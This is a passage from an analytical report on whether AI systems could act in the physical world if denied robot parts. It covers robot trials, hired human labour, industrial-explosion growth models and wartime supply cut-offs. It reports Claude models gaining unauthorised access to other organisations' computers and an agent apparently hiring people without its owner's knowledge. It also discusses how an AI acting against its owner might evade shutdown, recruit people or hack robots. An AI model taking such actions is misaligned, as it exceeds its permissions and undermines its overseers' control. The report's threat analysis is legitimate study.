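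OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment covered only one protein and that the work needed human oversight. A remote laboratory can also perform only a narrow range of actions. Ginkgo's machines can mix and measure liquids in thousands of tiny wells, but they can't assemble a pump.

### Machines that are already connected

An AI system whose suppliers refuse to sell it parts could also use robots that already exist. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps people use an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company divided eight of its employees, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its main advantage was in connecting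 to the robot and its sensors, where the other team followed bad advice from the internet and needed a hint from the organisers.

This was a small trial with two teams on one day, and the company was testing its own product. Claude could not yet do the job alone. When the organisers tried Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, without human help, it got stuck connecting to the robot.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, five of the programming tasks. It finished them in an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds over three runs, compared with 264 minutes for the earlier team that used Claude. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its moves to new tasks, but didn't help with the programming.

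Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the starting point, but could not correct the robot's movements well enough as the ball rolled off course. People using a hand controller had managed this with some practice. The model also did not have to control the robot's individual motors. The trial therefore shows that Claude can connect to a finished robot and write programs for it, but not that it can make the fine corrections needed to start a screw.

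Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory, slightly overstate the case when they write that digital AI acts on the world "only through human hands", since the robot dog and the Boston laboratory are counterexamples. But they are right that controlling a robot involves many separate skills. They point out that robot-control models still need to be adapted to particular tasks and bodies, and that even models trained on large, varied collections of robot data fail at some unfamiliar tasks. An AI system that can log in to a factory arm therefore can't necessarily do new work with it.

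### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, think that the lack of a body hardly matters. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that an AI system with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. They say it could get physical help by paying people, tricking them, blackmailing them or simply asking, and note that crime bosses have run their organisations from prison.

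Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could take over existing robots by hacking them or deceiving the people in charge of them. It might not have to, because AI companies might give their systems control of robot fleets. On this view, slow progress in AI offers little protection, because more robots will be available by the time the systems are capable enough to use them. They add that such a system might not need robots at all if it had a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

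The shop, the gym and the robot dog support the first part of this argument, that a digital system can have physical effects. The website's own examples are weaker. In one, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. This shows that people act on false information from a machine, but they did no useful work for it. In another, many users demanded the return of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering them, after OpenAI withdrew it. They wanted to keep the product, but that doesn't show they would carry out its instructions.

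The comparison with crime bosses is also incomplete, because a prisoner who runs a gang usually built it before going to prison, and its members know that he can reward or hurt them. An AI system without such an organisation would have to recruit one while the people it approached could still walk away. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system much more intelligent than any person would be much better at recruiting. That may be true, but today's AI shop managers can't confirm or refute it, because an agent that forgets its own attendance policy is far less capable than the system Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

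### How people can stop or slow the work

All these routes depend at some point on people, who can refuse, ask questions or report what they have seen. If an AI system has to negotiate with people, they can also influence it and work against its plans. In an earlier vending-machine experiment at *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists talked the AI agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*.

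People who know they are working for an AI may still not know what the work is for. The gig worker who assembled the gym recognised Bengt as a bot and carried on, as most people probably would with a harmless job. Workers on RentAHuman see the description of their own task but not its wider purpose. Someone asked to assemble an ordinary pump would see no reason to refuse, even if the pump was meant for something harmful, so human refusal works best when the task itself looks wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that marketplaces need filters that consider how harmless-looking steps combine.

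Basic screening can catch some of the openly suspicious tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found advertisements for fraud, impersonation and other abuse, which they say the site was not screening out. They wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. But they developed the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially if the people posting them knew what the rules flagged.

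Checks on payment and identity are another obstacle, since a bank or a landlord normally wants to know who the customer is. Luna passed these checks because Andon Labs signed the lease and provided the card. The checks on RentAHuman apply more to workers than to employers. YeckehZaare found that workers were asked to prove their identity in 30.9% of the tasks. In the February data, the site labelled all 99 software-posted listings as coming from a "human", so workers couldn't reliably tell whether a program was hiring them.

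An AI system also has to find out whether the work has been done. Bengt had a camera in the room, but an agent that hires a stranger across town depends on what the worker sends back. In YeckehZaare's audit, 37.1% of the tasks asked for photographs. A photograph may show that a pump exists, but not whether its seals hold. The AI system could pay a second person to test the pump, but that adds cost and another chance for someone to ask questions.

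Finally, human labour limits how much the system can do. If a person needs half an hour to assemble a pump, one full-time worker can make 16 a day, or 4,000 in a year of 250 working days. A hundred pumps would take that worker less than seven days, but a million a year would take 250 people, plus others to inspect the pumps and manage the staff. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, expects AI systems to be "bottlenecked by physical labour".

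### Acting for an owner or against one

In the shop, the laboratory and the robot trials, the AI system was doing what its owner wanted. This makes physical action much easier, because the owner can lawfully rent a workshop, open a bank account, employ people and sign a contract with a factory. So if joint makers refuse to sell, the owner has to spend more on wages and wait longer, but the work can still go ahead.

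A system acting against its owner's wishes loses most of this help. The owner can cancel its card, cut off its internet access or shut it down, so it has to avoid attention while it finds money and people. Anyone it hires might contact the owner or the police. At Andon Market, the staff who review Luna's decisions and can override them would become obstacles. An agent's success with a company's support is therefore weak evidence that it could act alone.

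An AI system does not need to own a machine to misuse it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the group behind the robot-dog trials, has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. These incidents make Yudkowsky and Soares's concern about hacked robots more plausible. However, after breaking into a computer, an AI system must still control whatever machine is attached to it, and people nearby may be able to switch the machine off.

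An agent might also hire someone while doing its assigned work, even though its owner neither forbade this nor expected it. Mehta and Deshkumar found possible signs of this on RentAHuman. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, had posted parts of a larger task, and another agent account had advertised an urgent delivery. The researchers could not rule out that people were directing both accounts, but if they were not, the owners may not have known about the hiring until they were billed.

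## How does the answer change from one action to a self-sustaining industry?

A refusal to sell robot parts may fail to prevent a single act and still prevent a large industry. The comparison here covers three scales:

- A single act, such as opening one valve or assembling one pump. One machine or one hired person can do it.
- A fleet, such as a million robots in factories and warehouses. People still supply the parts, repair the robots and run the power stations.
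- A self-sustaining industry, which makes and repairs its own machines and computer chips without people, starting from ore.

To carry out a single action, an AI system needs only one substitute for the scarce hardware, and it has to work only once. A second-hand arm, a crude gripper with good software or a gig worker with a screwdriver would each be enough, and suppliers of robot joints cannot block them all. A fleet of robots needs a substitute that somebody can supply in huge numbers, and an industry without people has to make every part itself.

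### Magnets for one robot, a million and a billion

An advanced humanoid robot contains about 4 kg of NdFeB magnets, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*. Argus Media cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg.

Estimates of world magnet output vary more, and the figure of about 300,000 tonnes a year lies between two others. MarketPublishers' *The Global Rare Earth Magnets Market 2026-2036*, a weak source because it is a sales page for a market report, puts demand in 2025 at nearly 385,000 tonnes. Adamas Intelligence says in *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's annual output. At 4 kg of magnets per robot, that implies output of about 215,000 tonnes, though Adamas may have assumed a different weight.

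The table shows how long the world's factories would take to make the magnets for each number of robots if they made magnets for nothing else.

| Robots | Magnets needed | At 215,000 t a year | At 300,000 t a year | At 385,000 t a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 kg | 0.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 million | 4,000 t | 7 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| 1 billion | 4 million t | 19 years | 13 years | 10 years |

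A million robots would need 4,000 tonnes of magnets, which would not cause a shortage. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* forecasts demand of more than 60,000 tonnes from electric vehicles in 2025, 15 times as much, so robot makers could get what they need by outbidding a few carmakers. If China refused to sell them magnets, the problem would be much more serious. China makes 94% of sintered magnets, and the rest of the world makes about 18,000 tonnes a year. The robots would need over a fifth of that, and every other buyer China had cut off would be bidding for it too.

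The 4 kg figure may be too high for many current robots. Argus expects 890,000 humanoids in 2030 to use about 3,200 tonnes, or 3.6 kg each. But it puts current demand below 35 tonnes and this year's production at 50,000 to 100,000 robots, which is less than 0.7 kg each. Many of today's humanoids may be small, or the 35 tonnes may refer to an earlier year.

A billion robots would need far more factories, so shortages would limit the builder even if every supplier were willing to sell. Ore is less of a problem, because the robots' four million tonnes of magnets would contain roughly 1.2 million tonnes of rare earths, and known reserves exceed 90 million tonnes. Dysprosium is the element in shortest supply, and it makes up 2% to 4% of magnets that have to work at high temperatures. If all billion robots needed such magnets, they would contain 80,000 to 160,000 tonnes of it. Miners have to process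 50 to 100 times as much rare earth material to get it, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Producing enough would therefore take 10 to 41 years of mining at the 2024 rate, although robots with cooler motors could use less dysprosium or none.

### What a fleet of millions needs

Gears would limit the size of a robot fleet before magnets did. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, estimate that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They also divided the world's annual output of each component by the number in one robot. By this calculation, there are enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, enough strain-wave gears for a million, and enough precision planetary gearboxes and RV reducers for 500,000. These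 limits assume that humanoid makers get the entire supply.

A million humanoids would therefore take at least two years to build at today's gear output. The low limit for planetary gearboxes is surprising, since they are the easiest kind to make. It is probably low because customers have ordered few precise ones so far, and new factories could raise it.

Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. Building a new factory would take six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though an American car plant could convert in six to ten months. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with gears.

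Past emergencies give some evidence of how quickly factories can expand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold per year before the wartime mobilisation and 2.8-fold per year after it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with government money. These cases suggest that large increases are possible, but governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make.

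The forecast assumes that people run everything. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Denain and Rivière do not discuss magnets, but at 4 kg of magnets per robot, this production would use 40,000 tonnes a year, or 13% of world output, so magnets could become a second constraint.

Denying access to parts also works better against someone building a fleet of robots than against a small workshop. Their figures imply 22 gears per robot, so a million humanoids would need 22 million gears. A middleman might resell a few hundred gears unnoticed, but not 22 million.

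### Tenfold growth with human hands

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes how AI might expand physical production in three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build things at the atomic scale (nanotechnology).

The first stage does not depend on robot parts. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would use the recordings to advise each worker, improve factory processes and coordinate large projects. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says the increase could happen within a few years.

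The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three rough estimates. The first is that workers become about twice as productive, based on studies finding that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is a threefold gain from better organisation, based on the gap between top firms and average ones. The third is that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers displaced by AI move into manual work. The product is 12, rounded to 10.

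This is probably too high for an economy with its present machines. Top firms may be more productive partly because they employ better workers, in which case the first two factors overlap. They may also own better equipment, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. Better organised staff at a steelworks will not get ten times as much steel from furnaces that already run at full capacity. But even doubling output would allow a lot of growth without any new robots.

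The second stage depends on how fast robots and their factories can double in number. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Hadshar and Davidson use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

Comparing what factories produce with what they cost gives one estimate of how fast industry could grow. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all that output consisted of new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night and having AI manage them better could shorten this to a year or less.

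The other method is to estimate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. Hadshar and Davidson lengthen this to one or two years to account for building new factories quickly instead of renting space in old ones. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

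The payback method is less reliable when specialised parts are scarce, because $100,000 in robot earnings can pay for another robot only if one is for sale. If gears or magnets limit production, higher earnings mostly raise the price of those parts. The first method avoids this problem, but it treats all factories as interchangeable, as if a food plant could make machine tools.

In a note they describe as rough, Hadshar and Davidson expect doubling times of about a year in one place and a few years in another. They expect growth to accelerate because each doubling of production makes robots cheaper, and they think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Their evidence for such short times is that fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that such fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could build a machine that does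 it.

### An economy that copies itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time with much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

His method, which the LessWrong series sets out in full, uses input-output tables. These are government accounts of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. With data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out, they show how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested all its output. The balance is:

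x = Ax + Dx + gKx

- x is the list of outputs of all 398 industries.
- A holds the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D holds the replacements for worn-out equipment.
- K holds the buildings and machines each industry needs per dollar of annual output.
- g is the growth rate, the same for every industry.

The calculation finds the growth rate g that satisfies this balance with no industry's output below zero. Suppose there is a single industry, and each dollar of its annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents' worth of machines. The remaining 45 cents can buy new machines, so the stock of machines grows at 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60% a year compounded continuously, and doubles in about 14 months.

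To replace workers, Binder adds robots at $30,000 each and the computers to run them. With realistic factory hours, more expensive mining and short construction delays, the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If every plant ran continuously, it would double in nine months. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double in 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also lets producers change their methods, for example by using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

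Binder writes that robots and computers ten times as expensive would not slow growth significantly. But in the first part of the series, higher costs raise the doubling time at current factory hours from about 1.2 years to just over two. Expensive substitutes for robot parts would therefore slow such an economy considerably but not stop it.

These growth rates describe an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. The United States today makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow this fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates the fastest way to shift today's economy to heavy industry while keeping people's consumption at its current level. It measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Energy output does not double within the first two years in any scenario. It doubles after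 about four years, and again roughly two years later.

The model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. According to the series, this is broadly comparable with Epoch AI's forecasts. The first 20 million robots would need 80,000 tonnes of magnets, about a quarter of one year's world output. If the total doubled over 12 months to reach 300 million in the eighth year, the 150 million robots added would need 600,000 tonnes, twice what the world makes now. The magnet industry would have to triple to supply them and its existing customers. Many of these robots could be simpler machines with fewer motors, and so need fewer magnets. But the model does not treat magnets as a separate industry, so it cannot show whether enough would be available in time.

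### How much of the work needs hands?

Binder also used occupational data to break down the jobs that this kind of economy would need. Waiters, teachers and lawyers are not among them, because they do not help to make machines. He divided the tasks that remain as follows:

- More than half are unnecessary or could be done from a computer, such as paperwork, data collection and coordination.
- 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes and trucks.
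- 8% consist of looking at something and judging it, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part.
- 33% require movement and manual skill.

About half of the manual work takes place in factories, 32% outdoors, and 18% in maintenance and repair. Binder expects the factory work to be the easiest to automate, because engineers can design the building and the product to suit the robots, and crude hands are often enough. Repair is much harder because every breakdown is different, and the broken part may be in a cramped space where the robot has to work by touch. He guesses that a few percent of tasks would be beyond today's machines even if AGI controlled them.

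He does not think this would hold growth back much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers whose other tasks had been automated could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is correct if the workers can learn the task and get to where it needs doing. If they cannot, and the task has no substitute, output cannot grow at all.

Even if Binder is right about growth, the industry would not be self-sustaining, because it would still depend on human work, however small the share. An economy that had grown 20-fold with every available person working on the last 5% of tasks would still stop if those people stopped working.

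### Mines, chips and repairs

The opposing case is that tasks that fall behind can hold back growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, a preliminary paper, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity in individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps by moving more tasks to the faster-improving machines, but they argue that weak links limit the resulting growth. A weak link is a task that limits the whole process because other tasks cannot replace it, which means an elasticity of substitution below 1 in the production formula.

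Some weak links are facilities that take years to build. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, and machinery for a magnet factory can take years to arrive. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China, from mines to magnets, would cost about $60 billion over a decade. Large companies and governments could afford that, but the equipment and know-how are harder to get than the money.

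The equation for a self-copying economy can show what such delays do. If every building and machine takes L years to become useful after somebody commits the materials, the growth rate g satisfies g × e^(gL) = g₀, where g₀ is the rate without delays. Starting from Binder's rate of 0.79 a year gives these doubling times:

| Delay for all capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years |
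| 3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 4.3 years |

The delay is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually, so a three-year delay corresponds to a six-year project. Even with ten-year delays, the economy would grow far faster than the world economy ever has. But the table describes an economy already growing at a steady rate. The start is different, because nothing can use a mine's output until the mine opens.

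Chips are the most contested example. A reader commenting on the first part of the series argued that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year could be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is very complex and has long lead times. The series' author replied that chips are a small share of the machines and buildings the economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by starting more projects at once. But the author had not investigated chips in detail and conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry category. The discussion also covered whether only the most advanced chips would be scarce, since older types are easier to produce in quantity. The problem would be smaller if AI systems could run on older chips.

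The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that computers still depend on people to maintain them. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and technicians to replace the parts that fail. Its power comes through lines and transformers that other people repair after storms. An AI system that got rid of those people before it had machines to replace them would eventually shut itself down.

This is a strong argument against a self-sustaining industry in the near future, because repair is the work that Binder finds hardest to automate. It is a weaker argument that humans would keep control, since technicians can keep a data centre running without knowing or approving of what its computers do. The need for repairs does not protect against a single act, which takes far less time than a transformer does to wear out. The argument applies only until robots can do the repairs.

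### Which assumptions decide the question

Both industrial-explosion analyses start with AI that can control machines about as well as people can. Binder says current systems are not close to AGI. He expects AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots too, because jobs such as engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects will move. If he is wrong, and skilled repair work takes much longer to automate than office work, output could still grow with human help, but an industry that runs without people would come later.

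Binder's tables allow no substitution between industries, so a steelworks that lacks electricity cannot use more ore instead. Within each industry, however, the model assumes that a dollar's worth of one product is interchangeable with a dollar's worth of any other. It builds its robots from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and treats a strain-wave gear as no harder to produce than any other machinery of the same value. If output of a specialised part grows more slowly than its industry's output, and the part has no good substitute, the model overestimates growth. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge a similar risk in their own estimates.

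The outcome also depends on whether outsiders keep selling to the industry while it is small. In a simple model from the second part of the series, investors divert a share of American output to an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13% of GDP a year, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1%, it still doubles in about 12 years, because compound growth makes up for a small start.

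But the automated sector in this model can buy whatever it needs from the rest of the economy. A sector that makes everything except magnets can grow only as fast as it can buy magnets, so if the magnet makers refused to sell, its growth would stop once its stocks ran out. If the refusal continued, growth could resume only when the sector had learned to make magnets itself or to build motors without them. With AGI doing the engineering, that could take much less time than it would take today's companies.

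## What happened when supplies of critical parts and materials were cut off?

Countries at war or in a trade dispute have often tried to stop an opponent's factories by cutting off a single input. Four well-known cases are the American bombing of Germany's ball-bearing plants in 1943, Japan's capture of Asia's rubber plantations in 1942, the halt in Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, and China's licensing of rare-earth magnets in 2025. The important facts in each case are how much supply the buyer lost, what it had in stock, what it could use instead, how long it took to recover and how far its final output fell.

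### The bombing of Schweinfurt, 1943

Ball bearings let a shaft turn with little friction by carrying it on small steel balls. American planners in the Second World War thought that Germany could not make weapons without them, and that a few factories supplied most of what it needed.

The idea came from the Committee of Operations Analysts, which the head of the US Army Air Forces set up in December 1942 to choose targets. Its members included financiers and a historian but no specialist in industrial engineering, according to *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the air force's official history. The committee recommended that bombers concentrate on "a few really essential industries" instead of doing a little damage to many. It thought destroying about sixty targets might paralyse the German war effort.

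The committee knew that stocks, substitutes and cuts in unimportant uses could make up for lost production, but it struggled to estimate by how much. Industry experts tended to assume that a country needed everything it was using. American railway managers, for example, said that any loss of capacity would have serious effects, but a closer study found that the United States could lose almost a third without harming its war effort. According to *The Cost of Schweinfurt* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, dismissed ball bearings and similar objectives as "panacea targets", though the article suggests that he mainly did not want the job of attacking them.

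Plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry that examined German factories and records. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the plants, and in September the plants' output was 35% of its earlier level. If factories elsewhere carried on as normal, Germany lost about a third of its total bearing production that month.

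A second raid on 14 October damaged only about 10% of the machines, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, because bombs wrecked factory buildings much more easily than the machine tools inside them. From the air, the raid had looked even more successful than the first, and Allied analysts estimated that it had destroyed over half of Germany's capacity to make bearings. The Americans lost 62 of the 291 bombers they sent. They could not sustain such losses, and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

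Germany had substantial stocks of bearings and needed fewer of them than the Allies had thought. A column on the economics website VoxEU summarises Mancur Olson's explanation. Many German machines contained ball bearings where a plain bearing, a smooth sleeve without balls, would have done. Engineers redesigned equipment to use plain bearings and saved the ball bearings for machines that could not run without them. Olson concluded that planners should identify the essential uses of a good, since hardly any good is essential in all its uses.

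Germany also bought bearings from neutral Sweden. A wartime report in Time described SKF, a Swedish company, selling Germany large quantities while American diplomats pressed Sweden to stop.

The German government appointed an official with unlimited priority over workers and materials, who spread production across more sites. Output had returned to its earlier level by autumn 1944, about a year after the first raids. The Strategic Bombing Survey found "no evidence" that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

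This finding is credible because the investigators checked production records against the testimony of German officials, and because it was unwelcome to the air force that had lost many crews. But a small effect would have been hard to detect because German arms output was growing quickly at the time, partly because many factories had been working only one shift and could expand production.

Suppose bearings made up 1% of the cost of German weapons. Under the production formula introduced earlier, losing a third of them would cut output by a third if the elasticity of substitution were zero, but by only about 3% if it were 0.1. The Survey could easily have missed a fall of 3%, but it would have noticed a fall of a third, so Germany clearly had stocks, substitutes or both.

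The raids might have done more harm if they had continued. German officials took them very seriously, and the Survey says they made good use of the four-month pause.

### A sustained attack on German oil, 1944

The Allies avoided this mistake when they attacked Germany's oil supply. Germany had little natural oil, so it made fuel from other materials in 13 large synthetic plants. These were its main source of oil and its only source of aviation fuel. Their output averaged 316,000 tons a month when regular attacks began in May 1944. It fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, a loss of about 95%.

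Germany again gave the repairs top priority and put as many as 350,000 people to work on them. They often restarted a plant within days, but the bombers kept coming back. At Leuna, the largest plant, workers had restored 75% of capacity by early July, but then another raid closed it. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, about one and a half times as much as on all the Schweinfurt factories. From the first raid to the end of the war, the plant produced an average of 9% of its capacity.

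Stocks of oil ran out after about six months. Synthetic oil was already a substitute for natural oil, so there was little left to replace it with. The plants were also too big and complicated to split up among many sites, the way Germany had split up bearing production. In early 1945 the German army gathered 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop a Soviet advance, but they had no fuel to move, and Soviet forces overran them.

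The same raids cut Germany's supply of nitrogen, which is used in both fertiliser and explosives. At first, the government kept munitions factories supplied by giving farmers less. Agriculture had received 54% of the nitrogen in 1943–44, and its planned share for the next year fell to 25% and then to nothing. By the end of 1944, there was nothing more to take from farmers, so workers began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

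The economic historians Harrison and Voth describe industrial economies as tough targets. Germany's economy eventually broke down, but it took the Allies far more time and effort than they had expected.

### American rubber, 1942 to 1945

In early 1942 Japan captured Singapore and then almost all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. This cut off 97% of the American rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). A tank needed a ton of rubber and a battleship 75 tons, according to *American Affairs*, and about 70% of all rubber normally went into tyres.

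American rubber stocks peaked in April 1942 at about 634,000 long tons (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne). At the 1941 rate of use, that would have lasted less than ten months. Some imports continued, mainly from Ceylon, Liberia and Latin America, but the country imported less from 1942 to 1945 than it had used in 1941.

Field largely blames Jesse Jones, the official who controlled much of the government's lending. Jones thought a cut-off was unlikely and waited for rubber prices to fall before buying more. In February 1941 he cancelled a planned synthetic rubber programme, and the memo explaining the decision claimed that existing stocks would last three years. After a fire destroyed more than 15,000 tons in a government warehouse, he reportedly remarked that it was a good thing the rubber had been insured, though insurance money could not buy more rubber once Japan held the plantations.

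The quickest way to cope was to use less rubber. The country had plenty of oil, but the government rationed petrol and set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour because driving less and more slowly made tyres last longer. Total rubber consumption fell by about half, from 781,000 long tons in 1941 to 394,000 in 1942.

Another possible source was guayule, a desert shrub that contains natural rubber. Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, had proposed in 1930 that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it in case war cut off supplies from Asia. Congress approved a planting programme three weeks after Singapore fell, but guayule takes four years to mature. Farmers ploughed up most of the crop before it had produced much rubber.

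That left synthetic rubber. The main type, known as GR-S, combines two chemicals, styrene and butadiene. American factories already made styrene, but nobody produced butadiene commercially. Polymer Science Learning Center gives the yearly output of GR-S:

| Year | GR-S output (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Production grew almost fiftyfold in one year and nearly fourfold in the next. Individual plants were built quickly. In West Virginia, builders started work on a butadiene unit in April 1942, and it was running by January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

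The programme could probably have moved faster. Planners had designed it around making butadiene from petroleum, which nobody had tried on a large scale, and the three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944. Plants that made butadiene from alcohol were simpler to build, and Field calculates that they supplied about three-quarters of the butadiene produced up to June 1944. He blames the choice of petroleum on Standard Oil of New Jersey, which wanted a market for its by-products after the war.

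The government built 51 plants for about $700 million and spent roughly $2 million a day to run them. A wartime article in Time put the price of GR-S at 36 cents a pound, compared with a peacetime average of nearly 10 cents for natural rubber. Field puts the cost of construction and two years of operation at about $2.2 billion. Buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million. This assumes that the purchases would not have raised the price above 20 cents a pound, which is plausible because Asian plantations had a lot of spare capacity.

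Synthetic rubber was also an imperfect substitute. Manufacturers had to mix it with natural rubber in almost every product, the mixtures took up to a third more labour to process, and aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. By 1944 the country had more synthetic rubber than it could use, while its stock of natural rubber was running out. Robot makers could have a similar problem. A company that finds substitutes for 12 of the 14 strain-wave gears in its robot still cannot build the robot without the last two.

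The rubber shortage did not stop the American war economy. Military production peaked in 1943, the year rubber imports were lowest. In 1944, about two years after the plantations fell, total rubber consumption was back to 91% of its 1941 level. But shortages were still serious enough that year that the army had to take tyres off vehicles at home to ship to Europe, and it accepted some new vehicles without any tyres.

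Field makes the stronger claim that a lack of rubber probably made it impossible to invade France in 1943. He estimates that an invasion would have required about 222,000 long tons more rubber than the United States used that year. Emptying the stockpile would still have left the country about 83,000 tons short. But he attributes the whole increase in rubber use between 1943 and 1944 to the invasion, which may overstate how much it required. He also acknowledges that there were too few landing craft. The lack of rubber may well have helped to delay the invasion, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other shortages.

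### Rare earths and Japan, 2010

In September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, although China denied ordering an embargo. China had also reduced its export quotas that summer, so buyers in other countries faced a shortage too.

China produced 97% of the world's rare earths, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014), so it appeared to be in a very strong position. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* treats the episode as a test of what a country can achieve with a near monopoly on a material that high-tech industries need.

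The political scientists Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the case because it should have been one of the easiest for sanctions to succeed in. Instead, they found that companies adjusted in many ways that reduced the cost to Japan. They argue that estimates of a sanction's cost are unreliable if they ignore how the market for that particular product works.

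Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* describes some of these adjustments. China could not police thousands of small miners, and some of their output reached buyers through neighbouring countries. Oil refineries temporarily switched to other catalysts. Magnet makers changed their alloys to use less rare-earth material, and some manufacturers adopted technologies that did not need it. Prices rose sharply in 2011 but soon returned to their pre-crisis level. The newsletter campaigns for free markets and so has a reason to stress how well markets coped, but its account fits the academic findings.

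It is less clear how much stockpiles helped, because private companies held them. Some buyers needed so little that even a small stockpile would have lasted. The American defence industry, for instance, now accounts for less than 0.1% of world demand for rare earths, according to Human Progress.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that China's restrictions led foreign manufacturers to develop new technology. It argues that this response can be strong enough to leave those manufacturers better off, even if the restrictions hurt them at first.

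Buyers learned to use less of the scarce elements, but they still got most of their magnets from China, which makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets. Once prices fell, there was less reason to pay for factories elsewhere, so China could still cut buyers off again.

### China's magnet licences, 2025

In early April 2025, China retaliated against American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. The rule also covered magnets with added dysprosium or terbium, which help them withstand heat. Exports were still allowed, but licences took a long time to get.

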